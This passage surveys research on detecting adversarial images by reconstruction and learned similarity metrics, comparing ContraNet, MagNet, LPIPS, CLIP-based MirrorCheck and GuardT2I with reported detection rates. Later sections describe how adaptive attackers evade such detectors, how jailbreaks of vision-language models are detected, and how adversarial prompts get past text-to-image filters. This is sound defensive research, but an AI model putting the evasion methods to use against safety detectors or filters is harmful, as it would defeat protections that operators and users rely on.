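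ContraNet also helped classifiers that were trained on attacked images. Yang and colleagues tested four of these with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, which targeted only the classifier. Robust accuracy rose from 57–64% to 80–85%. The classifier that was most robust without ContraNet gained the least, going from 64.5% to 80.3%.

Yang and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into ten broad ones and trained a version of ContraNet on 256 by 256 pixel photographs. It detected between 92.6% and 96.2% of attacks at the 5% limit. They also shrank large photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and reused the encoder and generator from CIFAR-10, adjusting only the learned comparison to the new images. This version detected about 87% of attacks. The method can therefore work on larger images, but distinguishing ten broad classes is much easier than distinguishing the thousand in full ImageNet.

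### What MagNet's pixel distance contributes

On CIFAR-10, MagNet also uses a second kind of detector, which compares the classifier's outputs for the input and its reconstruction, so the difference between 92.6% and 76.7% does not reflect only the choice between a learned and a fixed metric. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested MagNet's pixel comparison without that second detector, using the L1 distance. The table shows the share of successful attacks the pixel comparison detected on four datasets, including SVHN, which contains house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes.

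| Dataset | Clean images flagged | PGD, smaller budget | PGD, larger budget | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2% | 100% (32/255) | 100% (64/255) | 40.6% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 65.7% (8/255) | 93.0% (16/255) | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 0.6% (8/255) | 0.7% (16/255) | 13.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.9% | 0.6% (8/255) | 0.6% (16/255) | 7.9% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the L1 detector flagged PGD images slightly less often than clean ones, so it was useless against this attack. On MNIST, it flagged every PGD image. Its detection rate on SVHN was in between, plausibly because a cropped house number has less fine detail than a photograph of a frog or a truck. The same autoencoder design can reconstruct it more evenly, so the perturbation stands out more.

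A pixel distance can start to work abruptly as the attack budget grows. Against the single-step FGSM attack, the detector caught 3.1% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. Apparently, the residue stood out from the normal variation in clean scores only at the larger budget.

Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, but their threshold produced only 0.8%. A looser threshold would have caught more attacks, and their autoencoders and classifier differ from those in the ContraNet paper. Even so, a detector that can't distinguish attacked images from clean ones at one threshold is unlikely to catch three-quarters of the attacked images at a slightly looser one. Most of MagNet's 76.7% therefore probably comes from comparing the classifier's outputs.

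MagNet's uneven results on traffic signs support the same conclusion. At the 5% limit it detected only 44.3% of PGD attacks on GTSRB, but 98.6% of EAD attacks and 96.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. The difference probably comes from when each attack stops, because poor reconstructions of road signs would not explain such a large gap between attacks. With the settings that Yang and colleagues used, EAD and Carlini-Wagner stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. Reconstructing the image is then often enough to change the classifier's output back, and the second detector detects that change. PGD continues past that point and may leave the classifier so confident in the wrong label that the small correction makes no difference.

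The main comparison of systems is largely between two trained networks, ContraNet's comparison network and the protected classifier that MagNet uses for the same purpose. Their reconstructors also differ, since ContraNet's receives the predicted label and MagNet's uses only the image. The 16-point gap combines the effects of both differences.

High detection rates for PGD at 8/255 don't require reconstruction either. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested NIC, a detector that learns how clean images normally activate the classifier's layers. It detected all the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, though it also flagged 10% of clean images. It detected only 61.7% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. ContraNet's consistency across four attacks, with detection rates between 89% and 94%, is more impressive than its result on PGD alone.

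### The missing comparison

Neither *MixDefense* nor the ContraNet paper reports how well L2 or cosine similarity works on ContraNet's reconstructions, although Yang and colleagues reject both measures. The closest substitute for that comparison is the SSIM check, which uses a lenient threshold.

The omission matters because fixed distances may work much better with ContraNet's generator than with MagNet's autoencoder. A wrong label can change much of the generated image, and in the earlier worked example L2 caught 96% of attacks when the change was large and the clean reconstructions were good. Part of ContraNet's success might therefore come from the generator, and L2 might detect many of the same attacks. The published results are also compatible with clean reconstructions varying so much that only a trained comparison can distinguish them from attacks.

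The experiment would take little work. It needs one set of clean images, one set of attacked images, and reconstructions of both from the same generator. Each distance would get its own threshold, set to give the same false positive rate. Someone who already has a trained ContraNet could score each image against its reconstruction with L2 and cosine similarity in a few lines of code.

### Changing only the distance

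Researchers have made this kind of comparison for a related task, out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising images unlike those a model was trained on, such as a house number given to a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The reconstruction method is similar, but nobody has tampered with the images, and there is usually no predicted label to contradict. The unfamiliar images also tend to differ from the familiar ones in many obvious ways, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks.

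Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed Lift, Map, Detect in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*. The method divides an image into an 8-by-8 grid, hides half the squares in a chessboard pattern, and has a diffusion model fill them in. The model was trained only on familiar images, so it should fill the gaps badly when the image is unfamiliar. The detector repeats this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and uses the median distance between the original and the ten reconstructions as its score.

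Liu and colleagues then tried four distances, keeping everything else the same. SSIM and mean squared error are fixed, and mean squared error ranks images of equal size as L2 does. The other two use networks trained for other purposes. LPIPS compares the internal features an image network computes for each picture, and the other is the cosine distance between embeddings from SimCLRv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images. The table gives the AUC for three pairs of datasets, with the familiar pair first. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

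| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Mean squared error | SSIM | LPIPS | SimCLRv2 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| KMNIST / MNIST | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.920 |

In the middle row, squared error gives an AUC of 0.155 and LPIPS gives 0.992 on the same reconstructions. Squared error does far worse than guessing because the house numbers usually had lower errors than the familiar photographs. House numbers are simpler pictures, so even a model that has never seen one can fill in the gaps with small pixel errors. One could treat low errors as suspicious instead, but only after learning that the unfamiliar images would be simpler.

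When the unfamiliar images are the more complex ones, squared error can do very well. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the familiar images were house numbers and the unfamiliar ones came from CIFAR-10. A plain autoencoder with squared error reached an AUC of 0.981, against 0.914 for Lift, Map, Detect with LPIPS. (The two methods use different reconstructors, so the distance is not the only difference.)

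The first row is less favourable to learned measures. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but of other objects, so a detector has to respond to content. SimCLRv2 did best, but its score of 0.713 is still weak, and SSIM slightly outperformed LPIPS. On KMNIST and MNIST, SSIM and SimCLRv2 were nearly equal. Liu and colleagues recommend LPIPS as a default because it was competitive on all three pairs, but they note that other measures may suit particular domains.

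Using more reconstructions per image almost always improved the AUC with each of the four distances, and most of the benefit came from the first few. A diffusion model's output varies from run to run, and taking the median across reconstructions removes some of that variation. An operator can therefore improve a fixed distance without training anything, but has to run the generator several times per image.

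### When both sets of images are equally hard

A larger comparison gives a more even result. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) add different amounts of noise to an image and have a diffusion model rebuild it each time, for a total of 100 reconstructions. They measure each reconstruction's distance from the original image with mean squared error, LPIPS, or both. They then convert each measurement to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies from the average for familiar images at the same noise level, and average the Z-scores to get the detection score.

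Over 15 pairs of datasets, squared error had the higher AUC on eight, LPIPS had the higher AUC on six, and they tied on one. LPIPS was far better when the familiar images were CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers (0.985, against 0.402 for squared error). Squared error was clearly better when the familiar images were house numbers and the unfamiliar ones were celebrities' faces (0.997, against 0.875 for LPIPS).

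Eight of the 15 pairs are especially relevant to adversarial examples, because the "unfamiliar" images are the familiar ones turned upside down or mirrored. Flipping an image leaves its colours, contrast and amount of detail unchanged, so neither set is simpler than the other. In the other seven pairs, the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different datasets. The following AUCs are averages of Graham and colleagues' results for each group.

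| Pairs | Squared error | LPIPS | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different datasets (7 pairs) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| A dataset and its flipped version (8 pairs) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

LPIPS loses its advantage when the two sets are equally complex. Some of these pairs are nearly impossible for any detector because mirrored photographs often look natural, but the result is similar for the upside-down images alone (0.72 for squared error and 0.70 for LPIPS). Much of LPIPS's advantage in this task therefore seems to come from handling datasets of unequal difficulty.

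A detector of adversarial examples rarely has that problem. Clean and attacked images show the same subjects, and a small perturbation hardly changes how much detail they contain. Squared error is thus unlikely to rank them in the wrong order, as it did with the house numbers, and replacing it with LPIPS might bring a much smaller gain than the rise from 0.155 to 0.992. Clean images would still vary in difficulty, which would make their scores harder to separate from those of attacked images.

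This argument applies to ready-made measures such as LPIPS, which were not trained on reconstructions. ContraNet's comparison network was trained on pairs that differed only in the label used to make the reconstruction, so it may respond to a changed object where LPIPS does not. The out-of-distribution results cannot show whether it does.

The measurements support using a fixed and a learned distance together. In Graham and colleagues' tests, the combination beat both single measures on nine of the 15 pairs, equalled the better one on two, and fell short of it by less than 0.02 on the other four. Yang and colleagues likewise found that ContraNet's three checks together outperformed any one alone. ContraNet rejects an image if any check fails, so each added check brings its own false alarms, whereas Graham and colleagues average Z-scores. With averaging, two moderately suspicious values can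 together raise an alarm, and a normal value on one measure can cancel a slightly high value on the other.

A simple formula can also work well on learned features. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reconstructs the features that an image network extracts from a picture, instead of its pixels. With CIFAR images as the familiar set, mean squared error between the original and reconstructed features gave an average AUC of 0.86 over six unfamiliar datasets. Features from several layers of the network generally worked better than those from a single layer. So when a detector performs poorly, squared error is not necessarily the cause. A triplet network also applies a simple formula to learned features when it measures L2 distance between embeddings.

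No distance metric can make up for a model that reconstructs every image well. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) reports that Lift, Map, Detect performs poorly when its diffusion model is trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet covers so many kinds of photographs that the model also fills in unfamiliar ones convincingly. The paper instead compares a classifier's internal features and its outputs for the original image and the reconstruction. Its examples include unfamiliar images that one of these measures catches and the other misses.

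## Using general-purpose pretrained embeddings

LPIPS and SimCLRv2, two of the measures in those comparisons, are a middle way between pixel formulas and a comparison network like ContraNet's. The designer takes a network M that someone has already trained for another purpose, leaves its weights alone and applies a simple formula to its embeddings. The usual formula is cosine similarity, which gives the detection score

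s(x) = 1 − cos(M(x), M(R(x)))

On pixels, this formula had the same weaknesses as L2. Here it compares embeddings, and the results depend mostly on which network produces them. The designer doesn't need triplets or attacked images to train M, but M's original task determines which image differences affect its embeddings.

### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates how different two images look to people. It uses a network that has learned to classify photographs, and the calculation has four steps:

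1. Run both images through the network and keep the features from several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one per channel. One channel might respond to vertical edges, for example, and another to fur.
2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, square the differences, and multiply each by a weight for its channel.
4. Average the results over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

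As a formula,

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p Σ_c w_lc (a_lpc − b_lpc)²

where l runs over the layers, p over the N_l positions in a layer and c over the channels. The scaled features of the two images are a and b, and w is the weight.

Suppose one position has two channels, with features (3, 4) for the input and (4, 3) for the reconstruction. Scaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so both squared differences are 0.04. With weights of 0.5 and 2, this position contributes 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10.

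Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a small patch of an image and two distorted versions of it, asked which version was closer to the original, and fitted the weights so that LPIPS would predict the answers. If every weight were 1, the example would give 0.08, which equals 2(1 − cos) for the two lists. LPIPS is therefore closely related to cosine similarity, but with weights, and differs from the pixel version mainly in comparing network features instead of pixels.

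### How LPIPS responds to adversarial noise

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SSIM and LPIPS to compare attacked CIFAR-10 images with their clean originals, before and after four kinds of diffusion-based cleaning. The attacks targeted a classifier built on CLIP, a network described below.

| Image compared with the clean original | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
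|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.820 | 0.440 |
| Cleaned with DiffPure | 0.834 | 0.211 |
| Cleaned with REAP | 0.804 | 0.255 |
| Cleaned with FreqPure | 0.917 | 0.121 |
| Cleaned with MANI-Pure | 0.927 | 0.113 |

By SSIM, DiffPure hardly brings the attacked image closer to the original, and REAP moves it slightly farther away. By LPIPS, both methods remove roughly half of the distance. Adversarial noise thus counts for much more in LPIPS, relative to the changes a diffusion model makes, than it does in SSIM. (The attacked images that Yuezhang and Wei measured had a much higher SSIM, about 0.965, so the attacks here may have been more visible.)

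A detector doesn't have the clean original, so it has to measure the distance between the attacked image and its reconstruction, for which the table gives only loose bounds. Since LPIPS adds up squared differences, its square root obeys the triangle inequality. For DiffPure, the square roots of the two distances from the clean original are 0.663 and 0.459, so the average score of an attacked image could be between (0.663 − 0.459)² ≈ 0.04 and (0.663 + 0.459)² ≈ 1.26.

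If the attack and the reconstruction error are unrelated in feature space, the two distances add up to 0.65. If DiffPure also moves clean images by about 0.21, an attack would triple the score, whereas in the earlier estimate for a diffusion model it raised the L2 score by only about 4%. That would be a large improvement, but the detector's quality would still depend on how much clean images differ from one another in LPIPS. The out-of-distribution results are a reason for caution, because LPIPS did no better there than squared error on flipped images.

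### CLIP embeddings

The LPIPS weights were learned from people's judgments of distorted image patches. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from whole images and their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder produce embeddings in the same space. For example, a training batch of four images and their four captions gives 16 possible pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the four true pairs and lowers that of the other 12. Two photographs of dogs on sofas tend to have similar embeddings, even if their pixels have little in common, because similar captions fit both.

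CLIP's image encoder comes in several versions. RN50 and RN101 are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are transformers, which divide the image into square patches and relate them to one another. ViT-L/14 is the largest of the five.

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that even small attacks noticeably changed the cosine similarity between an image's CLIP embedding and that of its clean original. This might be unexpected, since captions seldom mention faint noise. The embeddings tended to move in a common direction, and moved farther as the perturbation budget grew.

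A simple detector can use this movement without reconstruction. Krakover and colleagues scored photographs from Tiny ImageNet by how far their embeddings were from where this movement leads. At a budget of 8/255, the AUC was 0.94 for FGSM and 0.89 for PGD. It was only 0.66 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.67 for DeepFool, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

The full method compares the image with ten phrases, such as "An image with noise", and uses 200 clean images to learn which similarities are normal. The choice of phrase matters a great deal, since one phrase separated clean and attacked images poorly even though it meant nearly the same as two of the successful ones.

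These results complicate using CLIP to compare an input with its reconstruction. The similarity is supposed to fall because the two images show different things, but an attack can also move the input's embedding directly. This may push it farther from the reconstruction's embedding or, as one MirrorCheck result suggests, closer to it.

### MirrorCheck: caption the image, then redraw it

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024; since revised) extends reconstruction from class labels to whole sentences to protect vision-language models. These models take an image, often with a question about it, and answer in text. An attack might make one describe a photograph of a dog as "a plane on a runway".

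The basic detector works as follows:

1. The vision-language model describes the input image.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the description.
3. An image encoder, usually from CLIP, computes an embedding of each picture.
4. The detector raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is below a threshold.

If the description is right, both pictures should show a dog. If the attack has succeeded, the new picture shows a plane while the input still shows a dog.

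The text-to-image model receives only the description of the input, whereas ContraNet's generator also gets an encoding of colours and textures. Even when the input is a clean photograph of a dog on a sofa, the text-to-image model will draw a different dog and a different sofa, so a pixel comparison would measure mostly irrelevant differences. Fares and colleagues reject SSIM because it may give a low similarity score to two pictures that look different but have the same meaning. They report no test of SSIM, but the case against pixel formulas is stronger here than for ContraNet, whose reconstructions are meant to match the input's pixels.

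Using only a description also limits what the detector can catch. If an attack changes the speed limit on a sign from 30 to 80, the detector can catch it only if the description mentions the number, the text-to-image model draws it correctly, and the CLIP embeddings differ enough when one digit changes. If the description only says "a speed limit sign", the generated image provides no evidence of the attack.

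CLIP could compare the image with the description directly, without the drawing step. Fares and colleagues decided against this because earlier research had found that such models tend to ignore word order, so they have trouble distinguishing "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog".

### MirrorCheck's detection rates

Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images at a time. They report accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The table gives some of their results.

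AttackVLM tries to make the target model produce a caption of the attacker's choice. Its transfer version prepares the image using other networks, while its query version also refines the image using the target model's answers. Attack-MMFM only tries to make the answer wrong. The last column is for a version of MirrorCheck that picks its generator and encoders at random and slightly alters the encoders' weights. This version is meant to resist adaptive attacks, but the table doesn't include any.

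| Model and attack | MagNet | CLIP, image against description | MirrorCheck | MirrorCheck, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, AttackVLM transfer | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM query | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Img2Prompt, AttackVLM transfer | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA, Attack-MMFM | not tested | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| OpenFlamingo, Attack-MMFM | not tested | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
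| MiniGPT-4, AttackVLM transfer | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Comparing the image directly with the description worked badly in all 12 settings that Fares and colleagues tried, with accuracies between 0.51 and 0.62. This comparison uses the same formula and type of network as MirrorCheck, but one of the two embeddings comes from text.

The problem with word order cannot fully explain this result, because even an unordered list of words should reveal the mismatch if the model describes a dog as a plane. AttackVLM's method may be part of the explanation. It prepares its images on models such as CLIP, according to *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), so an attacked image may also match the false description in CLIP's space.

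Comparing an image with text can work better if the detector measures how their similarity changes. CIDER, the detector in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), removes noise from the image with a diffusion model and compares the similarity before and after. Some images match their text better than others to begin with, and this comparison cancels part of that variation. CIDER caught about 80% of attacks in its designers' test. On the 12 settings of Fares and colleagues, its accuracy was 0.77 to 0.87.

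MirrorCheck performed worst on MiniGPT-4. In tests with RN50 as the encoder and UniDiffuser as the text-to-image model, the average similarity for MiniGPT-4 was 0.60 for clean images and 0.51 for attacked ones. When UniDiffuser was also the model under attack, the averages were 0.74 and 0.41. The lower similarity for clean images suggests that MiniGPT-4's descriptions led to less faithful pictures. The higher similarity for attacked images may mean that many attacks did not change the description much, which would have left MirrorCheck little to detect. However, CIDER reached 0.85 on those images, so they still contained detectable traces.

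MirrorCheck also works with ordinary classifiers, where the class name replaces the description. Against PGD, the randomised version had an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 for a DenseNet classifier and 0.76 to 0.78 for a MobileNet. ContraNet's result for PGD on CIFAR-10 at the 5% limit corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.94. The test conditions differ, but one would expect ContraNet to do better because its comparison network was trained for the task, while MirrorCheck's is general-purpose.

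Larger perturbations didn't make detection easier. With one encoder and the smallest change to its weights, MirrorCheck's accuracy on FGSM attacks against MobileNet fell from 0.85 at a perturbation budget of 0.1 to 0.78 at 0.3. A detector that measured the attack's residue should do better at the larger budget, so MirrorCheck seems to respond mainly to content.

All these accuracies may be somewhat higher than they would be in practice. Fares and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Finding this threshold requires attacked images, and on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it is also the threshold with the highest accuracy. This choice doesn't keep false alarms rare, and in the detailed results for the basic version, the false positive rate is usually between 8% and 25%, compared with the 5% limit in the main ContraNet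 tests.

### The same formula with different encoders

Fares and colleagues also ran the basic version with each of the five CLIP encoders. All five runs use cosine similarity, so the differences in accuracy come from the embeddings. The last column gives the results of averaging the five similarities before applying a threshold.

| Model and AttackVLM version | RN50 | RN101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | All five |
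|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, transfer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| UniDiffuser, query | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| BLIP-2, transfer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| BLIP-2, query | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Img2Prompt, transfer | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

In the first row, changing only the encoder lowers the accuracy from 0.92 to 0.37. For ViT-B/32, the attacked images were on average more similar to their redrawn versions (0.81) than the clean images were to theirs (0.75). The attack probably used this encoder, or a closely related one, to move the image towards the false caption. The redrawn picture shows what that caption describes, so its embedding is close to that of the attacked image. Fares and colleagues anticipate this problem and recommend averaging over several encoders.

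This explanation may be incomplete, because the same encoder reached 0.90 against the same type of attack when ControlNet, another image generator, produced the images. The threshold in the first row also can't come from the rule the paper describes, since that rule could never score below 0.5. In this set of results, the false positive rate nearly always equals the share of attacks missed, which suggests the threshold was set where the two error rates match.

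Averaging protects against a bad choice of encoder but doesn't improve on a good one. In every row of the table, at least one encoder does better than the average of all five. The largest encoder, ViT-L/14, is the weakest in every row except the first, so a more powerful network doesn't necessarily measure distance better.

Each encoder also needs its own threshold. With UniDiffuser under the transfer attack, RN101 gave an average similarity of 0.63 for attacked images and 0.82 for clean ones. With RN50, the averages were 0.41 and 0.72. A threshold of 0.57 would suit RN50 but miss most of the attacks with RN101.

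The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of network. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* includes a detector that uses no reconstruction. It averages the internal features of clean images and, separately, of attacked images, then classifies a new image by its cosine similarity to each average. The attacked images used to compute the average were made with SSA-CWA, and the detector was tested on images made with a different method, M-Attack. In one collection of photographs, the detector caught 4% of the attacked images when it used only features from the layer that passes visual information to the language model. Adding features from two early layers of the vision encoder raised this to 100%, with almost no false alarms.

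A pretrained space does not guarantee good detection, however. In one test on everyday photographs, the single-layer detector used averages from medical images and flagged every image, clean or attacked. The paper also tried reconstructing the internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with only a few active features, but the squared reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images. Squared error worked much better with the diffusion-based reconstruction of features described earlier, but that result was for unfamiliar images, not attacked ones.

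### Tests of MirrorCheck by other researchers

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested MirrorCheck on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. MirrorCheck's AUC, averaged over six attacks, was 0.56 for LLaVA, 0.50 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.60 for CogVLM. These averages are close to guessing, but only two of the six attacks, VAJM and UMK, add adversarial noise to the image. The other four manipulate the prompt or the picture in other ways.

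| Model | Four manipulation attacks, average AUC | VAJM | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| CogVLM | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

There is no reason to expect MirrorCheck to catch the manipulation attacks. One of them, FC-Attack, puts harmful instructions into a flowchart. If the model correctly describes the picture as a flowchart, the text-to-image model draws another flowchart, and the two images match. The poor results show that MirrorCheck is unsuitable as a general jailbreak detector, but they provide little evidence about how well it detects false descriptions.

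The perturbation attacks are closer to its intended use, and its AUC on them ranges from 0.26 to 0.91. Even these attacks aim to make the model comply with a harmful request, which doesn't require a false description of the image. The number of different images may also matter. VAJM can use one perturbed image with many harmful questions, so the AUC for VAJM may depend largely on how accurately a few pictures can be described and redrawn. That would help explain why it is 0.91 on one model and 0.35 on another.

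*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports similar averages for MirrorCheck, between 0.49 and 0.58 over five of these attacks. It hardly counts as a second test, because it comes from largely the same researchers and describes the same method.

Neither paper tests MirrorCheck on attacks that aim for a false description, so the evidence for its high detection rates still comes from its designers' own experiments, which used older attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* criticises MirrorCheck and other detectors for relying on older attacks, and cites a 2026 study in which a newer attack succeeded almost every time against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That paper's own experiments include recent attacks but do not test MirrorCheck.

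### GuardT2I: rebuilding a prompt

The same approach can protect models that turn text into images. An adversarial prompt may look like nonsense to a person and pass a word filter, yet lead the model to generate a sexual or violent image. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by ContraNet's lead authors, rebuilds the prompt from the embedding that the image model computes for it.

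A text-to-image model turns the prompt p into an embedding e, which guides image generation. An adversarial prompt works because its embedding encodes much the same meaning as that of an openly explicit request. GuardT2I gives e to a language model, which translates it back into ordinary words. The result should be close to the original prompt if that prompt is harmless, but should describe the image about to be generated if it is adversarial.

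The language model learns this translation from ordinary image captions, without any adversarial prompts. For each caption, training minimises

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1); e)

where y_t is the t-th word or word fragment of the caption. This is cross-entropy again, now for predicting each word from the embedding and the words before it. The captions are deliberately unfiltered, because a model that had never encountered explicit language could not produce it when translating an adversarial prompt.

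The rebuilt prompt then goes through two checks. The first searches it for forbidden words. The second uses an existing sentence-similarity model to compare it with the original prompt, and flags the input if their meanings differ too much.

Counting the letters that differ between two texts is the equivalent of a pixel distance, and the second check avoids it. By that measure, "a dog on a couch" is far from "a puppy on the sofa" but only one letter away from "a hog on a couch". A sentence embedding should put the first two phrases close together, much as CLIP does with photographs of two different dogs.

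GuardT2I's average AUC over six collections of adversarial prompts was 0.97. OpenAI's moderation service, the best of the existing filters in the comparison, averaged about 0.91. The difference was largest for prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an automated attack, where GuardT2I scored 0.99 and OpenAI's service 0.73. GuardT2I did worst on prompts written by people, at 0.93. These results are for the whole system, so the word list may account for part of the success.

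## What happens when the attacker targets the metric

An adaptive attack has to produce both a wrong label and a low detection score. A learned metric can make the low score easier to achieve because it is another neural network, with its own adversarial examples.

### How far a small change can move the score

Suppose for a moment that the reconstruction R stays fixed and the attacker changes only the input, from x to x′ = x + δ. With L2 distance between pixels, the triangle inequality gives

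| ‖x′ − R‖₂ − ‖x − R‖₂ | ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The score cannot fall by more than the length of the perturbation, which is at most 1.74 for a 32-by-32 colour image and a budget of 8/255. In the earlier example where a wrong label changed 300 pixels, the L2 score was 10.6 and the threshold for 5% false positives was about 8.0. The attacker could lower the score to 8.9 at best, so the detector would still flag the image.

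For a distance between embeddings, the limit is

| ‖M(x′) − M(R)‖₂ − ‖M(x) − M(R)‖₂ | ≤ K ‖δ‖₂

where K, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the network M can stretch the difference between two images. Ordinary training does nothing to keep K small. If K is 10, the same perturbation could in principle move an embedding by 17.4. Embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the limit rules nothing out. The network is also differentiable, which means that anyone who has a copy can calculate how each pixel affects the distance. Designers rely on this property to train the metric, and attackers can use it to mislead the metric.

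L2 has a weakness too, because the attacker can also change the reconstruction. An encoder and generator, or an autoencoder, computes R(x′) from the input, so the attacker can look for a perturbation that moves R(x′) towards the input. With a fixed distance, the attacker can therefore exploit the reconstruction network as well as the classifier, and a learned metric adds another network to exploit.

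### Attacking an L2 detector through its reconstructor

Results for capsule detectors show how much an attacker can weaken a detector that uses a fixed distance. These detectors rebuild an image from the vector for its predicted class. Qin and colleagues tested them with a "reconstructive attack", in which an attacker with full access to the network looks for an image that receives the attacker's chosen label and has a small L2 distance from its reconstruction. The table compares the share of attacks that succeeded undetected under ordinary PGD and under the reconstructive attack.

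| Dataset | Capsule network | Ordinary network, winning class only | Ordinary network, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% → 33.7% | 0% → 68.1% | 0% → 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% → 29.8% | 28% → 84.4% | 19% → 88.4% |
| SVHN | 46% → 79.2% | 90% → 97.9% | 86% → 99.3% |

All three detectors had caught every successful PGD attack on MNIST, but none caught every successful attack that also targeted the metric. Rebuilding from the winning class still helped the ordinary network, but only by one to four percentage points. The capsule network did better, partly because getting the chosen label conflicted more with keeping the reconstruction distance small. On MNIST, adding the distance requirement reduced the share of images that received the chosen label from 86% to 50.7%. If the attacker accepted any wrong label, however, the capsule network's undetected rate rose to 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST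 and 97.5% on SVHN.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) added two further checks to the capsule detector. The first rejects an image if another class's vector reconstructs it more closely than the predicted class's vector does. The second classifies the reconstruction and rejects the image if the label changes. The L2 threshold alone was not enough, and the second check was the most effective against ordinary PGD when false alarms had to be rare.

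On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 5% false positives, an adaptive attack got past the capsule classifier and all three checks on 28.9% of images. Two earlier detectors missed about 98% of adaptive attacks. But most of the protection came from the classifier itself, since the attack produced its chosen label on only 46.8% of images. The checks caught only about 38% of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

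### The argument from the label step

In *MixDefense*, Yang and colleagues argued that an end-to-end attack of this kind could not work against ContraNet. Gradient-based attacks trace the effect of each pixel through the whole system, but the only link between the classifier and ContraNet is the predicted label, which is the class with the highest score. If a tiny change to a pixel raises the score for "stop" from 0.90 to 0.91, the label remains "stop", and the reconstruction doesn't respond to the change in score. The gradient through the label is therefore zero, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the pixels.

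This argument overlooks an attacker who decides in advance which wrong label to aim for. With that label y held constant, the detection score is

d(M(x′), M(G(E(x′), y)))

and the encoder E, the generator G and the metric network M are all differentiable. The classifier has a gradient of its own. The attacker can work on both and never needs a gradient through the label.

More generally, a blocked gradient is a poor basis for security. In their 2018 paper on "obfuscated gradients", Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences only made gradients hard to use, and that attackers could get around them by approximating the blocked step. Yang and colleagues agree in their 2022 paper on ContraNet that attackers can easily circumvent such defences with approximate gradients or with attacks that only query the model.

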